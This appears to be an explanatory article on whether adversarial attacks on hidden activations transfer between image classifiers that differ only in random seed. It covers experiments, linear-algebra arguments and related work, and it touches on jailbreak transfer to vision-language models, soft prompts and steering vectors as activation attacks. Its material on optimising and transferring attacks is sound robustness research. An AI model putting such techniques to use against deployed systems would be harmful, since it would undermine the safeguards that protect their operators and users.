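# Do adversarial perturbations to hidden activations transfer between networks trained from different random seeds?

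## Hidden activations, random seeds and what it means for an attack to transfer

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through intermediate lists of numbers called hidden activations. An adversarial perturbation is a small change, found by optimisation, that makes the output wrong. Attackers usually apply it to the input, for example by slightly altering an image's pixels or adding an odd string of characters after a question. An attacker with access to the network's internals can instead alter the hidden activations partway through the computation.

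An attack transfers if it also works on a network other than the one used to optimise it. Attacks on the input often transfer, but Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that attacks on hidden activations mostly do not, even between image classifiers that share a design and a training set and differ only in their random seeds. They wanted to explain a difference between kinds of jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests it normally refuses. Text jailbreaks transfer between language models, yet two research groups had failed in 2024 to make image jailbreaks transfer between models that take both images and text. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that an image entering such a model through an adapter behaves more like a change to the model's activations than like a change to its data.

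### A small network

Suppose a network has to decide whether a scene is lit from the left or from the right. Its input is two numbers between 0 and 1: x₁, the brightness of the left half of the picture, and x₂, the brightness of the right half. It computes two hidden numbers and then a score:

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, 2x₂ − x₁)

s = h₁ − h₂

A positive score means "left". h₁ and h₂ are the outputs of two units, which together form a layer, a group of units that all take their inputs from the previous stage. The pair (h₁, h₂) is the layer's activation vector. For a left-lit picture with brightnesses (0.6, 0.5), the activation vector is (0.7, 0.4) and the score is 0.3, so the answer is correct. Real networks stack many layers, each with hundreds or thousands of units, but the same definitions apply.

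Writing the activation vector as (0.7, 0.4) involves choosing a basis, the set of axes along which the numbers are measured. Here each unit has its own axis. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, so that one measures how far the two units differ and the other how large they are together, the same point becomes roughly (0.21, 0.78). The new numbers contain the same information, but subtracting 0.2 from the first one now changes the activations in a different way.

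The multipliers in the formulas (2, −1 and so on) are the network's weights. Training starts them at random values and adjusts them while running through examples in random order. A seed is the number that fixes these random choices. Sibling networks have the same architecture and training data but different seeds, so they end up with different weights but usually have about the same accuracy.

Training and attacking both rely on the loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. For a left-lit picture, a common choice is log(1 + e^(−s)), which is 0.55 at a score of 0.3. The loss gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each quantity increases. At the hidden layer it is about (−0.43, +0.43), so lowering h₁ or raising h₂ increases the loss at the same rate. Training uses gradients with respect to the weights to reduce the loss, while an attacker uses gradients with respect to the input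 or the activations to increase it.

### Size limits and success

Without a limit on size any attack succeeds trivially, so researchers cap the perturbation. An L-infinity limit of ε lets each coordinate move by at most ε, while an L2 limit caps the straight-line length of the whole change. The change (−0.2, +0.2) has L-infinity size 0.2 and L2 size 0.28. These are close only because there are two coordinates. In a layer of 10,000 units, an L-infinity limit of 0.25 permits an L2 length of 25. Under an L2 limit, the best small step follows the gradient, so it changes the most sensitive coordinates most. Under an L-infinity limit, it moves every coordinate that affects the loss by the full ε. The fast gradient sign method takes this L-infinity step once, giving x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ), where J is the loss. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) used this early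 attack as a baseline. With ε = 0.1 it turns the picture (0.6, 0.5) into (0.5, 0.6), and the score drops from 0.3 to −0.3.

A per-example attack is fitted to one input. A universal attack, in the definition Gupta and colleagues use, is a single perturbation that causes errors on arbitrary inputs. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025) makes the same distinction. Adding (−0.2, +0.2) to the small network's hidden layer is modestly universal, because it lowers every score by 0.4 and so flips every left-lit scene that scored below 0.4.

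An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer, and a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives the particular class the attacker chose. In either case, the perturbation is optimised on a source network and then tried on another, which is called the target network whether or not the attack is targeted. A targeted attack can do a lot of damage to the target network and still have a low success rate. With ten classes, a perturbation that made every answer wrong, with the errors spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, would produce the chosen class only about one time in nine.

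Measures of transfer vary as well. The benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, uses the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked images that a network gets wrong. Kurakin and colleagues also report a stricter transfer rate, which counts only the images that the source network classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, and gives the share of those that the target network gets wrong. For their mathematical analysis, Gupta and colleagues define a transfer ratio, the harm done to the target network divided by the harm done to the source network. If (−0.2, +0.2) lowers the small network's score by 0.4 and a sibling's by 0.1, the ratio is 0.25. The ratio can be negative, since a perturbation that damages one network may make another more confident in the right answer, an effect that success rates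 don't measure.

### Three places a perturbation can go

The standard adversarial attack changes the network's input, and the network then computes all its activations from the altered input. The taxonomy of attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines an adversarial example as a modified test sample, close to the original, that changes the model's prediction in the way the attacker wants.

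Some input attacks are designed to disrupt an internal layer. The attacker still changes only pixels, but chooses the changes that most disturb the activations at a layer such as one in the middle of the network, instead of those that most raise the final loss. Wang and colleagues catalogue many of these attacks, including the Intermediate Level Attack, which enlarges the gap between the clean and attacked activations at a given layer. These are input attacks, although the literature often calls them feature-level or intermediate-level attacks, because the target network receives a picture and computes its own activations from it. Their results are relevant to the role of layers, but they don't test whether a change to activations transfers.

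An activation attack adds numbers to the activation vector at a chosen layer and lets the remaining layers run as usual. In the small network, adding (−0.2, +0.2) to (0.7, 0.4) gives (0.5, 0.6) and a score of −0.1, without changing the picture. An activation attack can put a layer into a state that no input produces. For example, activations of (1.5, 1.5) would require both halves of the picture to have brightness 1.5, but the maximum brightness is 1. What follows is about activation attacks, with input attacks on the same networks used only for comparison.

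### Why input attacks transfer, and how incompletely

Attacks on inputs transfer basically because networks trained on similar data with similar losses learn similar input-output maps. If two networks gave exactly the same output for every input, any altered image would harm both equally, whatever happened inside them. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) prove that two simple linear networks have identical best attack directions in input space if their internal representations differ only by a rotation or reflection.

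Earlier work tried to explain transfer by the shape of the learned function or by the data. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured decision boundaries, the surfaces in input space where a model's answer changes. For most pairs of models they tried, the boundaries were closer to each other than to the data points, so a perturbation that crossed one boundary by a small margin usually crossed the other. For two simple networks that classify handwritten digits, they found an average of about 44 mutually perpendicular attack directions per image on the source network, about 25 of which also worked on the target. For two convolutional networks, the figures were about 15 and 2. They also showed that transfer can fail, by building a variant of the digit dataset on which attacks did not transfer between a linear and a quadratic model.

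*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traced adversarial examples to patterns in the data that predict the label well but break under tiny changes. If so, networks trained from different seeds should share weaknesses because they learned from the same patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples, which it calls adversarial bugs, do not use such patterns. These bugs would be less likely to transfer between networks.

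Kurakin and colleagues tested how much input attacks transfer when only the seed changes. They trained two copies of Inception v3, an image classifier, with different initial weights and a different order of examples, and attacked each with perturbations of up to 16 brightness levels out of 255. The ranges cover transfer in both directions.

| Attack method | Error rate on the source | Transfer rate to the sibling | Error rate on the sibling |
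|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign (one step) | 65–66% | 56–58% | 52% |
| Basic iterative (many small steps) | 78–79% | 41–46% | 50–51% |
| Iterative, towards the least likely class | 99–100% | 13–15% | 32–35% |

The method that did the most damage to its source network transferred worst. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative methods overfit to the source network's particular parameters, but they did not test this. The last column also shows why the choice of measure matters. An error rate of 32–35% overstates the attack's success, because an ordinary Inception v3 in the same experiments got about 22% of clean images wrong.

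Changing how an attack is optimised can recover much of the success it loses in transfer. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues transfers attacks across architectures, which is harder than transferring them between seeds. A plain iterative attack succeeded on 99.6% of images on its source network but on only 7.5% to 36.5% on seven other networks trained in the standard way. The strongest attack that transforms the image during optimisation succeeded on 90.6% to 98.8% on the same seven.

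Toy networks give the clearest evidence that "similar input-output maps" needs qualifying. Stevinson and colleagues trained small models with more classes than hidden dimensions, changed only the seed, and tested input attacks across 45 pairs for each kind of data. When the input features were uncorrelated, 5% of attacks transferred, compared with 33% when features were correlated in pairs and 98% when the correlation pattern tied all the classes together. The models were more than 95% accurate, so two networks could agree on nearly all ordinary inputs and still be vulnerable to different perturbations. Input transfer depends on agreement in the small neighbourhood around each data point, which is a stronger condition than agreement on the data.

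So the benchmark for activation attacks is well below 100% and varies with the attack method and the data. A 15% transfer rate for an activation attack would be poor compared with one of these input attacks but ordinary compared with another.

### Where activations can be written to

Most users of a deployed system can change only its input. NIST lists six capabilities an attacker on a predictive system might have, including control of test data, model parameters and source code. The list does not include changing activations while the system runs, though this is possible in several settings.

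Anyone who runs a language model on their own hardware can feed it a learned continuous prompt, or soft prompt. A language model first converts each piece of text into a vector, and a soft prompt supplies vectors directly, which need not correspond to any text. Gupta and colleagues used soft prompts of 80 vectors as their activation attack on language models. Soft prompts intervene at the very first layer, so this attack is similar to an input attack. Steering vectors intervene at deeper layers. They push a model's behaviour in a chosen direction when added to its residual stream, the running vector to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. Steering is often benign, but it is the same operation as an activation attack, used for a different purpose.

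In collaborative inference, a small device runs the early layers of a network and sends the resulting activations to a server, which runs the rest. Yousefi and Debroy (2026), in *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference*, study how to detect an adversary who alters those activations to make the server misclassify. They also found that random noise at layer 20 of VGG19, an image classifier, reduced accuracy by 0.57 percentage points at a setting they call severe, which corrupted 30% of samples, and by 8.29 points at an extreme setting, which corrupted half. Networks tolerate a good deal of random noise in their hidden layers, so a random perturbation of equal size is a useful control for an optimised one.

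Language models can be split in the same way, as in *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026). Training can also be split among several parties, and *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025) lists shared activations among the exposed surfaces of such systems. Both papers deal mostly with the risk that someone could read private information from the activations. In principle, someone could also alter the activations through the same channel.

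Transfer matters most to an attacker who can write to a network's activations but can't compute its gradients. NIST calls partial knowledge grey-box, and one of its examples is an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters. If that attacker also had the training data, the obvious approach would be to train a second network from a different seed and optimise the attack on it.

### The question, stated exactly

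Sibling networks A and B are trained from different random seeds. We split both after the same layer and call the part before the split g and the part after it r, so A computes r_A(g_A(x)) and B computes r_B(g_B(x)). An attacker finds a perturbation δ, within a fixed size limit, that makes r_A(g_A(x) + δ) wrong. The attack transfers if r_B(g_B(x) + δ) is wrong too.

B's first unit receives the same number from δ as A's first unit did, and so on for every other unit. Nobody reorders the units, rotates the vector or fits a map from one network's activations to the other's. A and B also share no trained weights, which rules out two fine-tuned versions of one model. For an input attack on the same pair, the parallel question is about r_B(g_B(x + δ)). The first number in δ then alters the same pixel for both networks, whereas nothing in ordinary training gives B's first hidden unit the same role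 as A's.

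## The direct test on ten image classifiers that differ only in seed

Gupta and colleagues tested this on ten ResNet18 image classifiers, each with 18 layers of weights, that differed only in random seed. They trained all ten to about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks.

For the attack, they took 20 images from one class, A, and looked for a single perturbation that would make a network classify them as another chosen class, B. This made the attack both universal and targeted. They added the perturbation either to the pixels or to the activations at a chosen layer, and optimised it to raise the source network's probability for class B. They then applied the same perturbation at the same place in sibling networks not used in the optimisation. An attack counted as a success only if the sibling predicted B.

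They varied three settings:

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Place of the perturbation | Input, or layer 1, 5, 7 or 9 |
| L-infinity limit | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.0 |
| Number of source networks attacked together | 1, 3, 5 or 7 |

Attacking several source networks together is a common way to make input attacks transfer better. A perturbation that fools seven networks at once is less likely to depend on properties specific to any one of them.

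### Results

Activation attacks did far worse on the siblings than on their source networks, at every layer. Weak attacks can't explain this, because the activation attacks worked on their source networks about as well as familiar input attacks do. Input attacks succeeded on the siblings about as often as on the source networks, or slightly less often. Gupta and colleagues plot the individual success rates and describe the evidence for activation transfer as "little-to-no".

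A higher limit made the activation attacks stronger on the source networks but did not improve transfer. The number of source networks seemed to make no difference either. Attacks at layer 1 did occasionally transfer to some extent. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the siblings' activations may not have diverged as much by that layer.

It isn't clear how deep the other layers are, because Gupta and colleagues don't define their numbering. ResNet18 has one convolution, a layer that slides small filters across the image, followed by eight blocks of two convolutions each. If the numbering counts the first convolution and then each block, layer 9 is the end of the last block. If it counts every convolution separately, layer 9 is only about halfway through the network. So the sweep may not have tested the later half of the network.

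A revised version of the paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, uses ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, instead of CIFAR-10. According to the abstract, activation attacks on ImageNet classifiers also fail to transfer. The abstract gives no success rates and does not describe the classifiers as differing only in seed. They may have different architectures, in which case the failure would be less surprising. The paper was one of 20 spotlight talks, alongside 124 posters, at ICLR's *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI* workshop in April 2026. The workshop used double-blind review, but acceptance did not count as publication in conference proceedings.

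The revision also makes a stronger claim about the cause. In the 2025 version, Gupta and colleagues wrote that geometric alignment, meaning that two networks arrange their activations in matching directions, is enough for transfer and that other properties might be too. In the revised abstract, they call alignment the deciding mechanism. But the cases they list there of alignment restoring transfer involve language models and vision-language models, not image classifiers.

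### How large the perturbations were

An L-infinity limit means little without the scale of the numbers it applies to, and Gupta and colleagues don't give that scale for either kind of attack.

Image pixel values are commonly scaled in one of two ways. If they run from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.25 lets the attacker change each value by up to 64 brightness levels out of 255, four times the limit that Kurakin and colleagues used in their test on two Inception v3 siblings. A limit of 1.0 lets the attacker turn any pixel black or white. Many researchers instead divide pixel values by their standard deviation, which in CIFAR-10 is about a quarter of the full range, so the same limits come to roughly 16 and 64 levels.

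The difference matters because a large enough input perturbation can draw the target class. If class B is "truck", an attacker with a limit of 1.0 on the 0-to-1 scale could paint a crude truck over all 20 images, and any accurate classifier would probably answer "truck". That would count as successful transfer, but it would not reveal a hidden weakness that the siblings share. Drawing could also help explain why these input attacks transferred so much better than the targeted attacks of Kurakin and colleagues, only 13–15% of which transferred to a sibling. Universal perturbations may also transfer better because they have to work on many images, so they can't rely on the details of any one.

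The limits for hidden layers can be roughly compared with the size of a typical activation. ResNet18 uses batch normalisation, which rescales each channel of a layer to mean 0 and variance 1, then applies a learned scale and shift. Suppose the learned scale is 1, the shift is 0 and the values follow a bell curve. After the network sets negative values to zero, the root-mean-square activation is about 0.71. A limit of 0.25 is then about a third of a typical activation, and a limit of 1.0 is larger than a typical activation. The true figures depend on the learned scales and on how values add up across blocks, but the perturbations were probably not subtle.

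The number of units also changes from layer to layer. In the version of ResNet18 commonly used for CIFAR-10, the first convolution produces 65,536 activations per image and the last block produces 8,192. An L-infinity limit of 0.25 therefore allows a perturbation with an L2 norm of up to 64 at the first convolution, but only about 23 at the last block. Comparing layers at the same limit partly compares attacks of different strength, so the better transfer at layer 1 may not come from depth alone.

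The generous limits on perturbation size make the failure to transfer more convincing, because the attack worked on the source network and still could not steer the siblings to class B. Perturbations this large should have affected the siblings in some way, but the success rate doesn't show how.

### What the targeted measure misses

If a transferred perturbation made a sibling put all 20 images in class C, the attack's success rate would be zero. This could realistically happen with a universal perturbation, which pushes every image's activations by the same amount in the same direction. The experiment therefore shows that the attacker loses control over the sibling's answer, but not that the sibling is unharmed.

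The success rate can also overstate transfer. If a large perturbation makes a sibling give the same arbitrary wrong answer to every image, that answer will be B about one time in nine, and the sibling's success rate will then be near 100% by luck. Some of the occasional transfer at layer 1 could have arisen this way, though luck alone should have produced similar successes at the other layers.

Gupta and colleagues don't report a random-noise control for this experiment, but the main result doesn't depend on one. Noise would be very unlikely to send most images of one class to a particular other class, so the success on the source networks must come from the direction of the perturbation. Where transfer is close to zero, there are few successes that noise could have caused.

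The control would be valuable for measuring errors of any kind. One could separately add the transferred perturbation and random noise of equal size to the same layer of a sibling, then compare how many answers each one makes wrong. If the two caused equally many errors, the perturbation would have no more effect on the sibling than noise. If the perturbation caused clearly more, the siblings would share some sensitive directions, even though the attacker could not choose the resulting class. This test requires only the trained networks and the perturbations already found.

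The sample is also small. With seven of the ten networks as sources, only three remain as targets. Gupta and colleagues don't mention separate test images, and if they measured success on the same 20 images, each image accounts for five percentage points of the success rate. The sample is large enough to detect a gap as wide as the one they describe between input and activation attacks, but it is less suited to measuring a weak effect, such as a small benefit from adding source networks.

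### Input attacks between seeds can transfer without similar gradients

*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) provides a comparison for the input side. It compared a model of the fruit fly's visual system with ordinary convolutional networks trained on the same task, estimating the direction and speed of motion in short films. The convolutional networks came in three sizes, from about 8,000 to about a million parameters, and the transfer test used two seeds of each size.

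The input was a film of moving stripes. The attack altered its pixels, within an L-infinity limit, until the network's estimate of the stripes' direction was more than 90 degrees off. As a control, Dhawan added uniform noise at the smallest amplitude at which the attack had worked, and this reversed the estimated direction in none of 660 draws.

Dhawan then tried each successful perturbation on other networks at two sizes. One was the smallest size that fooled the source network, and the other was a fixed size for all networks, usually larger. The table also gives the average cosine between the networks' input gradients, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

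| Source and target | Transfer at the source's minimum size | Transfer at a fixed size | Cosine between input gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks, same size, different seed | 29% | 50% | −0.08 |
| Convolutional networks, different sizes | 27% | 43% | 0.03 |
| Different trained versions of the fly model | 15% | 61% | 0.14 |

The figures for different seeds come from only 24 trials, so 29% means 7 successes and 50% means 12. Dhawan treats them as descriptive. Dhawan also tested 50 trained versions of the fly model, which give far more pairs, and the choice of perturbation size mattered even more there. Attacks transferred between fly models less often than between the convolutional siblings at the minimum size, but more often at the fixed size. A transfer rate is therefore hard to interpret without the rule for scaling the perturbation.

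The convolutional siblings' gradients were almost unrelated, yet between a quarter and a half of the attacks transferred. A gradient describes only the effect of a very small change to the clean film, while a successful attack takes many steps and ends some distance from it. A plain pattern of stripes moving the opposite way also reversed the larger convolutional networks' output, at about twice the attack's amplitude. Dhawan considers the results consistent with attacks that concentrate opposite motion where the network is most sensitive.

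If so, the attacks transferred because any network that detects motion responds similarly to opposite motion in a film, much as any classifier that recognises trucks would respond to a painted truck. Activation attacks can't transfer this way, because a unit's role can differ between networks trained from different seeds.

### Why more source networks need not help

Gupta and colleagues did not measure how similar the ten classifiers' activations were, so the experiment shows that transfer fails but not why. They argue mathematically that it should fail if the classifiers' activations differ by a random rotation, but they acknowledge that real networks may differ in other ways. Their result for multiple source networks offers an indirect clue to the cause, though they did not test the inference drawn from it below.

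The small network from the previous section has the score h₁ − h₂. A sibling that stored the same two quantities in the opposite order would have the score h₂ − h₁. The attack (−0.2, +0.2) would lower the first network's score by 0.4 and raise the sibling's by 0.4. An attacker who optimises a single perturbation against both networks would gain nothing, because any change that lowers one score raises the other by the same amount.

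In a layer with thousands of units, one perturbation can harm every source network at once, but whether it harms a new network depends on what the networks have in common. Suppose each network's loss rises fastest along one unit vector at the chosen layer, and equally steeply in every network. Let ρ be the cosine between any two networks' vectors. Under an L2 limit, the best joint attack on n source networks points along the sum of their vectors.

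The harm to a network is proportional to the dot product of its own direction with that sum. For a source network this is 1 + (n − 1)ρ, since its own direction contributes 1 and each of the others contributes ρ. For a new network it is nρ. The transfer ratio is therefore

nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

| Cosine between networks (ρ) | 1 source | 3 sources | 5 sources | 7 sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
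| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

Adding source networks amplifies whatever the networks share, so if they share even a little, an attack built on seven sources should transfer much better than an attack built on one. If each network has its own coordinates, ρ is close to zero and adding sources does not improve transfer. The joint attack is then also weaker on the source networks, because it has to divide its budget among unrelated directions. With seven perpendicular directions, it does only 1/√7, or about 38%, as much harm to each source network as an attack on that network alone would.

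On this reasoning, the flat result from one source network to seven is evidence, though not strong evidence, that the siblings' sensitive directions have very little in common. The calculation assumes perturbations small enough that the loss rises in a straight line, and those in the experiment were probably large. Someone relying on the gradients of Dhawan's convolutional networks would have wrongly predicted almost no transfer. The targeted success rate also counts only outputs of class B, so it could miss a real increase in harm that fell short of producing that class.

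Work on image jailbreaks suggests the same conclusion. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025) were one of the two groups that had failed to transfer them. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, they found that attacking eight varied models together produced little or no transfer to other models. Attacking larger sets of models did improve transfer when those models were very similar to the intended target. We would expect this pattern if an image jailbreak behaves like an activation attack, as Gupta and colleagues propose, and if very similar models share some of their coordinates.

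## Why two networks can compute the same function in different coordinates

Gupta and colleagues use linear algebra to explain why activation attacks fail to transfer between networks. Two networks can give the same output for every input and still react differently to the same change in their activations, because they may represent the same information along different axes.

A two-dimensional example shows this. The small lighting network scores a picture as h₁ − h₂, which is the dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries) of its activation vector (h₁, h₂) and a readout vector (1, −1). Rotating both vectors a quarter-turn clockwise gives a twin network with activations (h₂, −h₁) and readout (−1, −1). For the left-lit picture, the original's activations are (0.7, 0.4) and the twin's are (0.4, −0.7). The twin's score is −0.4 + 0.7 = 0.3, the same as the original's. Rotating two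 vectors together never changes their dot product, so both networks give every picture the same score, including any picture an attacker has altered.

They don't agree once someone alters the activations directly:

| Change added to the activations | Effect on the original's score | Effect on the twin's score |
|---|---|---|
| (−0.2, +0.2) | −0.4 | 0 |
| (+0.2, +0.2) | 0 | −0.4 |
| (−0.2, 0) | −0.2 | +0.2 |
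| (0, +0.2) | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Of all changes of the same length, the first damages the original network most but has no effect on the twin, and the second does the reverse.

### The general result

Write the network as f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is a vector of H activations and w is the readout. Let Q be any invertible H × H matrix. The twin has activations Q⁻¹φ(x) and readout Qᵀw, where Qᵀ is Q with its rows and columns swapped. In the example, Q is a quarter-turn anticlockwise. The twin's output is

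(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · (QQ⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x) = f(x).

Because the two networks compute the same function, an attack that changes the input from x to x + δ changes both outputs in the same way, whatever the size of δ.

In an activation attack, the attacker adds δ to the activations after the network has computed them. This changes the original's output by w · δ and the twin's by (Qᵀw) · δ, which equals w · Qδ. The twin therefore responds to δ as the original would respond to Qδ.

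The harms are equal for every δ only when wᵀQ = wᵀ, which means that the two networks have the same readout vector. Q can still be far from the identity. In 512 dimensions, a rotation could keep w fixed and mix the 511 dimensions perpendicular to it, and every activation attack would still transfer perfectly. For a single δ, a weaker condition is enough: w · δ = w · Qδ. The change (0, +0.2) in the table meets this condition even though the two readouts are perpendicular.

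According to the abstract of *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, the theory shows that activation attacks fail between functionally identical linear models unless their bases are aligned. This is slightly too strong. The networks need to be aligned only along the directions that the readout uses, and some attacks succeed even without that alignment.

### A random rotation

Suppose the attacker wants to raise f and has an L2 limit of ε. The best δ has length ε and points along w, and it raises the original's output by ε‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. If Q is a rotation or reflection, dividing the twin's harm by the original's gives the transfer ratio

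R = (w · Qw) / ‖w‖².

This is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw, and also between the two networks' readouts. In two dimensions, a rotation of 60 degrees gives 0.5, 90 degrees gives 0 and 180 degrees gives −1.

Gupta and colleagues assume that Q is a uniformly random rotation or reflection, chosen independently of w and δ. Qw then points in a uniformly random direction, so R behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. That coordinate is as likely to be negative as positive, so the mean ratio is 0. The squares of all H coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/H, which is the variance of R. For large H, the average size of R, ignoring its sign, is about √(2/(πH)). Gupta and colleagues also bound the chance of a large ratio:

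Pr(|R| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−(H − 1)t²/2).

At H = 512 and t = 0.2, the bound is about 0.00007.

| Activations (H) | Average size of the ratio | Standard deviation | Chance of a ratio beyond ±0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 87% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 80% |
| 64 | 0.10 | 0.125 | about 11% |
| 512 | 0.035 | 0.044 | below 0.01% |

Transferred perturbations lose almost all their harm only in wide layers. In a layer with two activations, ratios near 1 and −1 are the most common, and with three, every ratio from −1 to 1 is equally likely.

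If the attacker chose δ without knowing Q, and δ has some effect on the original network, it would move about half of all random twins slightly in the opposite direction from the one the attacker wanted.

The experiment on ten image classifiers used an L-infinity limit instead, so the best attack moves every activation by the full ε. A similar calculation, which is not in Gupta and colleagues' paper, gives the ratio a standard deviation of ‖w‖ divided by the sum of the absolute values of w's entries. If the entries follow a bell curve centred on zero, this is about 1.25/√H, or 0.055 at H = 512, so the conclusion barely changes.

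### A random reordering

Two networks might also have the same units in a different order. The calculation below shows that a mismatch of axes doesn't always stop an attack. It is not from Gupta and colleagues, who don't treat this case separately.

Let Q put the units in a uniformly random order, and let m and v be the mean and variance of w's entries. Split w into a constant part, with m in every place, and the deviations from it. Reordering can't change a vector whose entries are all equal, so the constant part survives intact, while the deviations cancel on average. The average of w · Qw is therefore Hm². Since ‖w‖² = H(m² + v), the expected transfer ratio is

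m² / (m² + v).

For w = (1, 2, 3, 4), the mean is 2.5 and the variance is 1.25, so the expected ratio is 6.25/(6.25 + 1.25), or 0.83. Even the worst order, (4, 3, 2, 1), gives a ratio of 20/30, or 0.67. If the entries of w average zero, the expected ratio is 0 and the ratio's variance is 1/(H − 1), almost the same as for a random rotation.

An attacker who knew that two networks differed only in the order of their units could push every unit by the same amount, which would harm both networks equally. With w = (1, 2, 3, 4), this does 91% as much harm to the original network as the best L2 attack, but it does no harm if the entries of w average zero.

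Real classifiers are probably closer to the second case. For a perturbation that turns class A into class B, w is the difference between the two classes' readout weights. Swapping A and B flips the sign of w, so there is no general reason to expect its entries to be mostly positive or mostly negative.

### Siblings compute similar functions, not identical ones

The derivation has four premises: the networks compute the same function, a matrix relates their activations, that matrix is random with respect to w, and the output is a weighted sum of the activations. Real sibling networks satisfy none of these exactly, but some departures matter much more than others.

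In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-32 classifier on CIFAR-10 five times. Each run was about 91.7% accurate, but two runs typically gave different answers on about 8% of test images. Bhojanapalli and colleagues also proved that the share of images on which two networks disagree is at most the sum of their error rates, here about 17%. For the ten ResNet18s, which were about 95% accurate, the same limit is about 10%.

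The initial weights mattered more than the order of the data. When Bhojanapalli and colleagues fixed only the initial weights, disagreement fell to about 5.7%, but fixing only the order left it at 7.9%. With both fixed, runs on CPUs were identical, while runs on GPUs still disagreed on 3.7% of images because the hardware is not fully deterministic.

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports pairs of CIFAR-10 networks, trained from different seeds, whose test accuracy differed by more than one percentage point even after long training. But the networks that did best on one half of the test images had almost no advantage on the other half. Different seeds seem to produce networks that are about equally accurate but make mistakes on different images.

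The premise that the two networks compute the same function mainly supports the claim about input attacks. Even if it is false, we should not expect activation attacks to transfer, because a difference in function gives no reason for the networks' axes to line up.

### The relation between activations is only roughly linear

In the simplest networks, many different matrices could relate the hidden activations of two networks that compute the same function. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed two-layer linear networks. Multiplying the first layer's weights by any invertible matrix, and the second layer's by its inverse, leaves the output unchanged. They simulated random walks through the solutions to a task. The hidden activations drifted while the output stayed the same, and a linear decoder fitted at the start soon stopped working. A fixed perturbation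 would fail for the same reason, since both depend on the original coordinates.

An invertible matrix can stretch activations as well as rotate them, and stretching can raise the transfer ratio above 1. Suppose the first unit in a sibling of the lighting network has a tenth of the original's activation and ten times its readout weight. The sibling computes the same score, but the attack (−0.2, +0.2) lowers that score by 2.2, compared with 0.4 for the original, a transfer ratio of 5.5.

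This kind of lopsided scaling is impossible when a solution has the smallest possible weights. Braun and colleagues proved that the hidden activations of two such solutions can differ only by a rotation or reflection. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pushes training toward these solutions. They also found that robustness to noise in the weights limits the differences to rotations and reflections, but robustness to noise in the inputs and good performance on new data do not.

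When a layer's units apply max(0, ·), fewer changes of coordinates preserve the network's function exactly. Reordering the units does, as does scaling a unit up and its outgoing weights down by the same factor. A general rotation does not, because it can require negative activations, which these units can't produce. The twin in the opening example has such activations. For these layers, a random rotation is therefore only a simplified model of the mismatch between networks trained from different seeds.

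*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) proved a theorem about the last layer of nonlinear networks: a large family of models learn representations there that are unique up to a linear transformation. In its experiments, models came closer to this uniqueness as they and their datasets grew. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues set out the theorem's conditions in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025). The two models must give exactly the same probabilities for every input and label, and their representations must be varied enough, which requires more labels than activations. GPT-2, a language model, has about 50,000 possible next tokens, which is easily enough labels. The theorem doesn't cover the ten classifiers that Gupta and colleagues attacked, because a standard ResNet18 has 512 activations before its readout and CIFAR-10 has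 only ten labels.

Two models can also produce nearly equal probabilities without having linearly related representations. Nielsen and colleagues constructed pairs of models that arrange the classes differently. As they lengthened the readout vectors, the divergence between the models' output probabilities fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear map relates two representations perfectly, stayed at 0.001 or below.

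They saw a milder version in practice when they trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with only two activations in its last layer. In one run, the representations of trucks lay between those of cars and ships, and in another they lay between those of cars and horses. The two runs had nearly the same test loss, but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. Two activations leave little room for ten classes, so this probably exaggerates the problem for ordinary networks. In the same paper's synthetic experiments, wider networks learned more similar representations.

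*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) measures how well simple maps fit pairs of independently trained models. The errors below are average errors divided by the diameter of the cloud of activations.

| Pair | Error after the best rotation and overall scaling | Error after the best linear map |
|---|---|---|
| Two ResNet-18 classifiers | 0.206 | 0.175 |
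| Two Pythia-160M language models | 0.150 | 0.131 |

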